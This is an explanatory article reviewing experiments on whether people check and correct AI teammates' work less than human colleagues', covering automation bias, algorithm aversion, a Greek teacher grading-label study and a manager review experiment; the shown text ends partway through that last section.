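# Do people challenge AI teammates less than they challenge human colleagues?

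## What does it mean to challenge an AI teammate, and when should people do it?

An AI teammate is an AI system that an organisation presents to its staff as a member of their team, with a role in shared work. The same system is an AI tool if people use it as they would a spreadsheet, without giving it a role of its own. AI teammates now draft documents, submit computer code and join discussions. They also make mistakes, which employers expect the people working with them to catch. Research on AI teammates builds on much older psychological research into how people respond to advice from machines.

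Suppose a finance department's organisation chart lists an AI system alongside two human analysts, as some firms' charts now do. The AI drafts next year's budget and sets the travel line far too low, because it copies the figure from a year when hardly anyone travelled. The manager reads the summary, finds it clear and approves the draft. Would the manager have approved the same draft as readily if it had come from one of the analysts?

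Challenging a contribution means testing or opposing it. The manager could have checked the travel line against the ledger, asked where the figure came from, corrected it, argued that the whole forecast was too optimistic, or refused to sign. Only some of these challenges leave a trace. A manager who checks the ledger and finds nothing wrong has challenged the draft, but the signed budget looks the same as it would if nobody had read it.

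### How researchers measure challenge

The most direct way to measure challenge is to plant errors in a piece of work and count how many of them people catch. Where the task has a right answer, researchers can also measure how far a person's final answer is from it. In working systems, they often count overrides, where a person replaces the system's output with their own decision. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. A reviewer who overrides 30% of outputs may be doing well if the system is wrong that often, but is doing badly if it is almost never wrong. Researchers can also count the questions people raise in a meeting or review. This measures effort, but a person can ask many questions and still miss an error.

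Psychologists who study advice have a more precise measure for numerical judgements. A person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travelled:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. An adviser says 163, and the person settles on 152. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. If they had settled on 149, it would be 0.30. Zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely.

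People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) describes this habit of putting more weight on one's own judgement than on advice as egocentric discounting. So an experiment in which people resist an algorithm's advice may show nothing specific to algorithms unless it also measures how much they resist a person's advice.

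The weight of advice formula is undefined when the advice matches the person's first guess, because there is no distance to move. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment on how patients with schizophrenia take advice, dropped 2.33% of answers for that reason. The larger problem is that movement toward a wrong number scores the same as movement toward a right one. A low weight of advice is a silent kind of challenge, but an experimenter can't tell from it whether the person reasoned carefully or just liked their own guess.

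The measures can also give conflicting results. In an experiment on medical software, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a person's, but agreed with the two equally often. A researcher would therefore report resistance to the algorithm only if they measured response time.

People's statements about what they would do are an even worse guide. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message from the cockpit's alert system, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flights of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

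### Three comparisons under one name

Studies of "trust in AI" or "reliance on AI" often compare different things and then report the results in the same words.

Some studies compare an AI with a human colleague. For example, researchers might give two groups of managers the same budget, which contains a mistake, and tell one group that an analyst wrote it and the other that an AI did. This is a labelling experiment, because only the stated author changes. Only a comparison between an AI and a person can show whether people challenge AI teammates less than they challenge human colleagues.

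Other studies compare an AI teammate with an AI tool. Both groups know that software wrote the budget, but for one group the software has a name and a job title. The result matters to a firm that is redrawing its organisation chart. But the comparison leaves out the human colleague, and people might challenge both versions of the AI more than they would challenge a person.

Much of the older research compares people who get advice from a machine with people who get none. If those with the machine's advice miss more errors, the machine has made them less watchful. But this design cannot rule out that a human assistant would have had the same effect.

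Some invented figures show how much the answer can depend on the comparison. Suppose managers who prepare a budget alone catch 70 of every 100 errors. They catch 55 when the draft comes from an AI tool, 50 when it comes from a human analyst and 45 when it comes from an AI teammate. One researcher could truthfully report that AI advice lowers the catch rate by 15 points, and another that calling the AI a teammate instead of a tool lowers it by 10 more. By the same measure, managers challenge the AI teammate 5 points less than the human analyst, but they challenge the AI tool 5 points more.

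There is some reason to expect people to challenge an AI more freely than a colleague. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, a review of research on mixed teams, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe that AI teammates impose less social and emotional burden than human ones. The manager who queries the travel line need not worry about hurt feelings, so the wish to avoid disapproval (normative influence) may matter less, even if the AI's opinion still counts as evidence (informational influence). They also note that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision. If the budget is wrong, the manager cannot share the blame with the AI as they would with a colleague, which is a reason to check it more carefully.

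### Automation bias: following the machine

Two research traditions make opposite predictions about how much people challenge AI teammates. The one that predicts too little challenge developed in aviation research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

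Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, a monitoring aid announced these events and gave instructions on how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

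The students with the aid made two kinds of error, which together are called automation bias. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). An error of commission is following a machine's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (about 65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none.

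The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their behavior very well. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aid helped the students overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Switching the aid off because of its failures would therefore have made the students less accurate overall.

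The experiment compared a machine's advice with no advice and included no human adviser, so it cannot show that people would have checked a human co-pilot more carefully. One proposed explanation suggests that they would not. Aviation Today connected the findings to social loafing, the habit of making less effort when others share the task, and described the computer as a "team member". If social loafing is the cause, people should also make less effort when they work with a human team member.

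### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The line of research that predicts people will challenge AI too much began with work on forecasting. Since the 1950s, researchers had repeatedly found that simple statistical formulas predict things like students' grades or patients' diagnoses better than experts do, yet people kept choosing the experts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why in *Algorithm Aversion*.

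In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers, using real application files to predict how each student had ranked among their classmates. Most participants first went through 15 forecasts and saw how well they had done, how well a statistical model had done, or both, while a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten further forecasts would depend entirely on their own predictions or entirely on the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank would earn a dollar.

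People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, including those who had watched it beat them. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a later review, notes that the effect appeared even in a domain where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. On this account, a manager who catches the AI's bad travel figure might distrust its next ten budgets but excuse an analyst who made the same mistake.

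In most of these studies, however, participants were choosing between a model and themselves, and people favour their own judgement. Only Study 4, with 354 participants, had them choose between the model and another person, which is much closer to the case of a colleague. The aversion to the model also appeared in that study.

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite tendency. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight) and let them revise their guesses. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from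 the algorithm and to 149 after the same advice from people. Participants also gave the algorithm more weight when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and guessed how attracted one stranger would be to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 other researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected aversion to the algorithm.

The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in the control groups of the 2015 studies had not seen a mistake either, and they preferred the model or were indifferent. People's preference also depends on whose estimate the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues let people stake a bonus on one of two estimates, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's,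 and 66% chose it over their own.

How people respond to AI advice can also depend on their expertise. In a further experiment, 70 American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm. In *Do as AI say*, an experiment with physicians, radiologists rated advice as worse when it carried an AI label, while doctors from other specialties showed no significant difference. But the pilots who shut down their engines suggest that such ratings may not match what people do.

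The early research predicts that the finance manager's trust in an AI will change with experience. The manager will give a new AI with no record the benefit of the doubt. A visible mistake may then reduce that trust more than the same mistake by an analyst would. If the AI runs for months without trouble, automation bias suggests that the manager will stop checking its work. All of this is extrapolated from experiments in which people pressed buttons or adjusted single numbers. None of those founding experiments involved finding a mistake deep in a long document.

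### Where the balance lies now

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. Each study measured how favourably people responded to an AI and to a human equivalent. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to the AI, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22). If responses were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person dealing with a human would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person dealing with an AI about 54% of the time.

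The individual results behind that average varied widely, from −2.04 to +1.53. The middle half lay between about −0.43 and +0.26, a range that includes both clear aversion and clear appreciation. People accepted AI more when they thought it more capable than a human. They accepted it less when it carried out decisions instead of only advising, and less when it looked or talked like a person. An AI with a name and a job is likely to do both, which suggests that people would challenge AI teammates more. But only 18 of the 287 results involved a humanlike AI. Acceptance has also risen over the years, and Li and colleagues describe the reluctance as small and shrinking.

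The nature of the task accounts for some of the spread. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch. A budget probably meets both conditions, but a decision about whom to promote probably fails the second. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which participants generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI and human advice about equally when they were only judging it. A manager who has to sign an AI's budget may therefore be warier of it than a colleague who only reads it.

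So the pooled evidence tilts slightly toward aversion, the opposite of what the worry about unchallenged AI would predict. But this is limited evidence, partly because researchers use even the term "algorithm aversion" differently. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some reserve it for cases where the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of algorithms. Acceptance, in the analysis by Li and colleagues, also covers attitudes as well as decisions to use a system. Someone can tell a survey that they dislike the idea of an AI analyst and still approve its budget without checking the figures.

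### When less challenge is the right amount

Checking takes time, and some checks are not worth making. Suppose, using invented figures, that a proper check of a draft budget costs 40 dollars in staff time and catches 60% of serious errors, and that each serious error costs the department 2,000 dollars. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 2,000 = 60 dollars, which is more than it costs. If only 2% do, it saves an average of 24 dollars, and the department loses an average of 16 dollars per check. A check breaks even at an error rate of about 3.3%.

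If the analysts make serious errors in 5% of their drafts and the AI in 2%, a manager who checks the analysts' drafts but not the AI's is acting sensibly. A researcher who counted checks would correctly find that people challenge the AI less than they challenge their colleagues, but would be wrong to call this a failure. An uncaught error wouldn't prove the policy bad either, since at a 2% error rate about twenty of every thousand unchecked AI drafts will contain a serious error. If the error rates were swapped, the same behaviour would be overreliance, which means accepting wrong output. The opposite, underreliance, means rejecting correct output.

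The photograph experiment is a real case of this. The advice was almost perfect, so participants who gave it a weight of 0.45 did better than those who gave it 0.30, and would have done better still by adopting it completely. In a follow-up with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people and that the human adviser was a single person. The best policy would have been to adopt the algorithm's number and to go halfway toward the person's. Participants again gave the algorithm's number more weight than the person's but far less than it deserved, so they challenged the algorithm less than they challenged the person, though still more than they should have.

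The answer also depends on the cost of an error and the share of errors that a check catches. If a serious error costs 20,000 dollars instead of 2,000, checking pays at any error rate above about 0.33%, and the manager should check nearly everyone. Now suppose that errors still cost 2,000 dollars, but the AI's drafts read so smoothly that a check finds only 30% of them. Then even at a 5% error rate, a check saves just 30 dollars and no longer pays for itself, although the drafts are as faulty as before. The department would then need to improve its checks, because checking more often would not fix the problem.

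The error rate is the hardest number to estimate, and managers learn it slowly from ordinary experience. In a hundred checks, a manager should expect to catch three serious errors if the true rate is 5%, and about one if it is 2%. Even at the 5% rate, the manager would catch one error or none about one time in five, so the two rates can be hard to tell apart. Few managers will run the several hundred checks needed to distinguish them, so most will decide how closely to look on other grounds, such as the AI's reputation or the last mistake anyone remembers.

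## Do people correct the same mistake less often when it comes from an AI?

Managers who can't work out an AI's error rate may judge a draft partly by who or what they think produced it. Labelling experiments measure this effect, and some of the most direct evidence comes from schools. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had been given a plainly wrong mark. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the others that an AI grading system had.

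### A mark of 5 out of 10

Each teacher saw a student's answer to an exercise in their own subject, marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct part, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. In both cases, teachers could spot the three-point error by counting the correct parts.

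Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between this mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Error | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
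| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less fully if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the remaining gap by 22%. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that compares teachers of the same subject in the same county and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education and how generously each teacher had marked an earlier exercise. Without the adjustments for teacher characteristics, the difference is 0.26 points, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.49. The label very probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

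It is also unclear how many teachers the label affected. The average difference of 0.30 points could mean that every teacher raised the mark by slightly less, or that one teacher in ten left the 5 alone instead of changing it to an 8. Goulas and colleagues describe teachers as "less likely to adjust" the AI's harsh marks, which fits the second possibility better, but the average is consistent with both.

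Whether the mark was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's mattered much less than teachers' general failure to correct it fully. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they left an average gap of 1.38 points from the fair mark, nearly half of the original error. Some of this gap may reflect disagreement about the fair mark, since a teacher could think the one wrong part was worth more than two points. But such disagreement should be equally common under both labels, and the effect of the label held up when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. If these teachers are typical, a school would gain more from getting staff to correct every wrong mark fully than from getting them to treat the AI's marks like a colleague's.

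For the lenient mark, the AI label made no detectable difference. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), an account of the research from one of the universities behind it, reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the source. But the data do not show that teachers treated the two sources equally. The interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the label could have narrowed the gap by more than half a point, or widened it by more than it did for the harsh mark.

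This also makes it less certain that the direction of the error changed the label's effect. The two estimates in the table differ by 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the two groups are independent, so the difference would not be statistically significant. However, Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analyse all the teachers in a single model. The idea that people defer to strict machines but not to lenient ones is plausible, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more teachers in the lenient group.

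This is a fairly clean comparison between a person and a machine, but not quite between two teammates. The AI was a grading system without a name or a role, so it counts as a tool. The colleague was only described in an online survey, so a teacher could overrule them without embarrassing anyone. In a real staff room, teachers might be slower to correct a colleague they have to face the next day, which would shrink the difference or even reverse it.

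### Which teachers deferred to the algorithm?

Goulas and colleagues also examined which teachers the label on the harsh mark affected most. The AI label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 among those who rated themselves highly on technology, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and those who taught science or mathematics.

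One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, told Monash Business School that this was "counterintuitive and concerning", because schools might expect their most technically confident staff to be the best at catching an AI's errors. The evidence for a difference between groups is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because an effect can be clearly above zero in one group and unclear in another without the groups clearly differing. For example, the estimate for younger teachers might be somewhat too high and the one for older teachers somewhat too low. The paper warns that some of the intervals overlap, including those for age, and that readers should treat group differences cautiously.

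There are two more reasons for caution. First, the researchers tested nine characteristics, including gender, experience and whether the teacher had studied abroad. Even if none of them made a real difference, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one would appear significant, assuming the tests were independent. Second, teachers rated themselves on technology from −5 to +5, and the median was 4, so many in the "low" group may have considered themselves quite good with it.

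Before the experiment, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered a plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. They certainly planned to compare the human and AI graders, but the public part of the plan doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors or any of the subgroups. Another part of the record is closed, so they may have planned those comparisons too. For now, the finding about young and technically confident teachers is best treated as a hypothesis for someone else to test.

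### Did the algorithm seem more competent?

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the initial grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the grader's reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain the effect of the label. They propose that teachers left the harsh mark in place because a strict algorithm seemed competent.

The support for this comes from a mediation analysis, which tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. The analysis multiplies how much the AI label changed the ratings of ability by how closely those ratings went with the gap among teachers who had seen the same label. The result is the part of the label's effect that could have passed through perceived ability. For the harsh mark, this was 0.22 points, which the paper describes as about 73% of the total effect. The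 direct and indirect parts in the analysis add up to 0.34 points, not 0.30, so 64% may be a fairer figure. The estimate for perceived responsibility was 0.14 points. The researchers estimated each path separately and the ratings overlap heavily, so the shares can't simply be added together.

The paper's explanation of its harsh-mark result contradicts its own ratings. It attributes the positive figure for ability to the AI label being associated with higher perceived competence, but teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's whether the mark was harsh or lenient. If the AI label lowered the ratings, and teachers who gave higher ratings were more willing to leave the mark alone, then the effect through perceived ability should have made the gap smaller for both marks. The analysis shows this only for the lenient mark, where the figure is −0.29.

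Teachers rated a harsh human grader as less able than a lenient one, but they rated the algorithm about the same either way. So the gap in rated ability was smaller for the harsh mark because the human's rating fell, not because the algorithm's rose. Perhaps teachers hold harshness against a person but not against a machine. That still wouldn't explain why they deferred more to the grader they rated lower.

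The timing of the ratings limits what we can conclude from them. The researchers asked for the mark first so that questions about the grader would not influence it. This protects the main result, but the mark could then have influenced the ratings. A teacher who has just raised a 5 to an 8 has more reason to call the first grader incompetent than one who left the 5 alone. The labels were also assigned at random, but teachers' opinions of the grader were not. Teachers who generally trust other people's marks, for instance, might both rate graders highly and leave their marks alone.

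The experiment shows that the label changed the marks, but not why. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive and propose experiments that would vary the grader's apparent competence directly. For example, researchers could tell some teachers that the algorithm agreed with expert markers on 95% of papers and others that it agreed on 70%, and then compare their marks. In October 2025, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, on whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

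### Partners in chess and engineering

The teachers judged a single mark from a grader they would never deal with again. In *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (2023), Zhang, Chong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied something closer to teamwork, in which a person and a partner solved problems together. The partner was always an AI, but some participants were told it was human. People accepted the partner's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI.

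Carnegie Mellon University's *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, a summary from the same group, describes two such studies. In one, participants solved chess puzzles, and in the other they designed trusses, the frameworks of connected bars that hold up bridges and roofs. In both, they accepted the AI's decisions more often than a human teammate's.

This is good evidence that people opposed the AI less, but not that they missed more of its mistakes, because some of a partner's decisions are good. The researchers varied how well the partner performed, which significantly affected the joint results. The partner's supposed identity had no significant effect on them. The extra acceptance may have been too small to matter, or its benefits and harms may have cancelled out. If someone accepts ten more decisions from a partner who is right half the time, and can't tell the good ones from the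 bad, they will accept about five more of each and get roughly the same result as before.

Every mark in the experiment with teachers was wrong, so any extra deference made the result worse. If the researchers had mixed in correct marks, the teachers who deferred to the AI might have done better on those. A full test of whether people challenge AI too little needs both correct and incorrect advice, and a record of which advice people accept.

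### Doctors, civil servants and the missing difference

Other researchers have compared the two labels and found little or no difference in what people did. An early example is *Do as AI say*, the 2021 experiment in which radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labeled as AI-generated. In that experiment, 265 doctors (138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine) each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays. They received correct advice on six patients and wrong advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI.

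Wrong advice made the doctors much less accurate under either label. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other doctors. The label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. It may still have had some effect, since each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice and the result for the non-radiologists was not far from significance (p = 0.08), but a large difference would probably have shown up.

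Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) made a similar comparison in the public sector. In experiments with citizens and civil servants, they found no general automation bias.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (November 2025), had many more trials. In it, 46 people without medical training looked for broken bones in X-rays and said whether they agreed with the advice shown with each image. They saw the same 196 images twice, once with advice labelled as an AI's and once as other participants'. About a third of the advice was wrong. People agreed with 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice, and the label made no detectable difference to how often they agreed.

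They did respond about 90 milliseconds more slowly to the AI. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for and against the advice until one side reaches a threshold, and found that people needed slightly more evidence to answer when the advice came from the AI. A second experiment described the human advisers as expert radiologists, and the extra hesitation remained. This slight caution towards the AI is the opposite of what the teachers showed with the harsh mark, but in the first experiment it did not lead people to reject more of the AI's errors.

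Much of the other medical research doesn't compare AI advice with human advice, so it can't show whether people correct an AI's mistakes less often. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice, and in most of them the incorrect advice made people's diagnoses worse. The experiment with the 265 doctors suggests that wrong advice from a respected colleague would often make diagnoses worse too.

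The review also found that experts, and people with more confidence in their own ability, were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. This can be consistent with the finding that technically confident teachers deferred more, because confidence with technology may give people a reason to believe a machine, even though confidence in their own diagnosis is a reason to overrule it.

### What people say about an AI and what they do

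In several of these experiments, people thought less of the AI but followed it at least as much. The radiologists rated its advice as worse, yet their diagnoses were no more accurate when wrong advice came from the AI than when it came from a human. The Carnegie Mellon participants accepted more decisions from a partner they knew to be an AI, but when the partner performed badly, they described it as more competent and helpful if they thought it was human.

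On a scale from −5 to +5, the Greek teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average view of whether this was ethically acceptable was −1.33. Some explained their doubts in writing, including one who described AI as fair and accurate in science but not good at grading in the humanities. Yet the AI label on the harsh mark made the largest difference among humanities teachers.

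Attitudes to AI were also a poor guide to behaviour in an experiment on treatment decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. The wrong classification led most of the physicians to give those patients more doses. The researchers expected physicians who viewed AI favourably or believed the system was reliable to follow the classification more closely, but they found no sign of this.

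Studies that only ask about trust are therefore weak evidence about whether people challenge AI teammates less. Georganta and Ulfert ran two such studies. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), they asked 127 people to imagine working in a team of five that was planning an author's book tour. Partway through the project, either an AI or a human data analyst joined the team. The two were described identically otherwise. People rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human (3.75 out of 5, against 4.02). They also reported less affective trust in it, which rests on care and emotional ties (3.58 against 4.02). Cognitive trust, which rests on competence and reliability, was almost the same (4.24 against 4.28).

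The experiment also measured what the researchers call trust behaviours, and these did not differ either. Participants chose how the imaginary team should divide its work and respond to a change of plan. For example, letting the supervisor assign the tasks counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. These choices are weak evidence of whether anyone would correct the analyst's figures. Most people chose low-trust options whoever had joined, and the average score was 0.58 out of 4, which left little room for trust in the AI to be lower.

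In a second paper, *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) had pairs of students actually work together, choosing features for a fitness app by text message. One student acted as the designer and the other as the software developer. In some pairs, the researchers told the designer that the student playing the developer was an AI. The developers in every pair had practised writing in the concise, factual style that people expect from a chatbot, so the pairs differed in how the developer was labelled but not in how the developer was trained.

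Designers again trusted the supposed AI less, but this time cognitive trust was lower (3.95 against 4.25) and affective trust was about the same, the reverse of the result from the imagined team. The pairs performed equally well, although performance depended on sharing information that only one member had. In teams of three, the researchers found no sign that a supposed AI member lowered trust in the team by lowering trust in that member. *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that these teams did not differ in performance or on the other measures of trust either.

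The effect of an AI teammate on trust depended on the type of trust, the size of the team and whether the team was real. Performance didn't change in this task. No one planted errors in the developer's contributions, so the results cannot show whether lower trust would have made the designers more critical. If a staff survey finds that employees are wary of their AI teammate, these experiments don't give their employer grounds to conclude that they are checking its work.

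The label can also affect how credible people find advice more than whether they think someone should take it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people read health advice attributed to a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The attributed source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it (measured by partial eta squared). Both effects are small, and participants were not making decisions about their own health.

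### When does the label matter?

The teacher experiment suggests that the direction of a mistake matters, and the direction of an AI's mistake may be easy to overlook. A travel budget that an AI sets too low is an error on the strict side, much like the harsh mark. No one has shown that the result applies to budgets. If it does, a manager would be less likely to correct the low budget when it came from an AI than when it came from an analyst, but might scrutinize an overly generous budget equally from either source.

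The direction of an error can also affect how people respond to it, regardless of whether the error is attributed to an AI. In the bone-fracture experiment, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to accept wrong advice that missed a real fracture than wrong advice that reported one in a healthy limb. This difference did not detectably depend on whether the advice came from an AI. The teachers also corrected the lenient mark less fully than the harsh one, even when it came from a colleague, perhaps because it is harder to take marks away from a student than to add them.

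The task probably matters as well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) lists the type of task and the level of automation as signs of whether people are likely to follow an algorithm too much or too little. People have good reason to expect a computer to be strong at chess and truss design, and participants in both tasks accepted the AI's decisions more often. People may be less sure what to expect from an AI that reads X-rays, and the two X-ray experiments found no difference in acceptance. This fits the earlier finding that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

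The hardest cases may be those in which people cannot easily see the error. Goulas and colleagues deliberately gave the teachers a checklist that showed the right answer, so that any difference would come from reluctance to overrule the source and not from ignorance. A manager reading a long document or a developer reading unfamiliar code has no such checklist. They may rely more on the supposed author because they have less other information, or they may look harder because they know nobody has checked the work for them.

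Then they have to judge from whatever signs of competence the work itself offers, and these can have a large effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis to physicians, who always knew that the advice came from an AI. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, physicians followed the AI 31% of the time if they saw its standard output and 30% of the time if it set out its reasoning step by step. But when it gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors themselves draw up, they followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time.

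## Does giving an AI a name and a job title weaken the checking of its work?

The Greek teachers reviewed marks given by an AI that had no name or position in the school. Some firms now give their AI systems both. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human staff. It later withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*.

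Presenting AI as a teammate or employee is fairly common. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. They found that 31% of managers said their leaders present AI this way, and 23% said AI agents appear on their firm's organisation chart or on a chart of who does what work.

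Wiles and colleagues invent an example of such an "AI employee", a finance department system called Heath Ledger. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts a memo recommending whether to pay. It has a job description and monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must approve each payment. The same software could do all this as an AI tool, though the manager would then be the author of the result instead of a reviewer of someone else's work.

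### Five flawed documents and three authors

To see whether that difference affects checking, Wiles and colleagues gave the managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

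- The manager had drafted them with an AI tool, which they had recently started using.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. Alex had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart, and was a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere.

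The accounts of ALEX-3 and Alex match closely, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether managers check an AI teammate less than a person, though calling Alex a recent hire might lead managers to check Alex's work a little more. The comparison between ALEX-3 and the tool is harder to interpret because the two accounts differ in the name, the reporting line, the place on the chart, the length of the relationship and who did the drafting. Any of these could explain a difference in how managers treat the work.

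The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines two things. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flags. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but poor precision, and one who flagged a single obvious error would have the reverse. The F1 score is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

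Suppose the documents contain 20 errors (an invented number) and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which are real errors. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and the F1 score is 0.47. If only six of the ten flags were real errors, the F1 score would be 0.40. A drop of 0.07 therefore roughly corresponds to missing one more of the 20 errors and raising one more false alarm.

### No average effect, but a large one in some firms

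Of the managers surveyed, 857 came back for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Across all 813, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no significant effect on F1 scores or on requests for further review. Managers assigned the AI about three more points of responsibility out of 100 when it was called an employee, but this difference was significant only at the looser 10% level.

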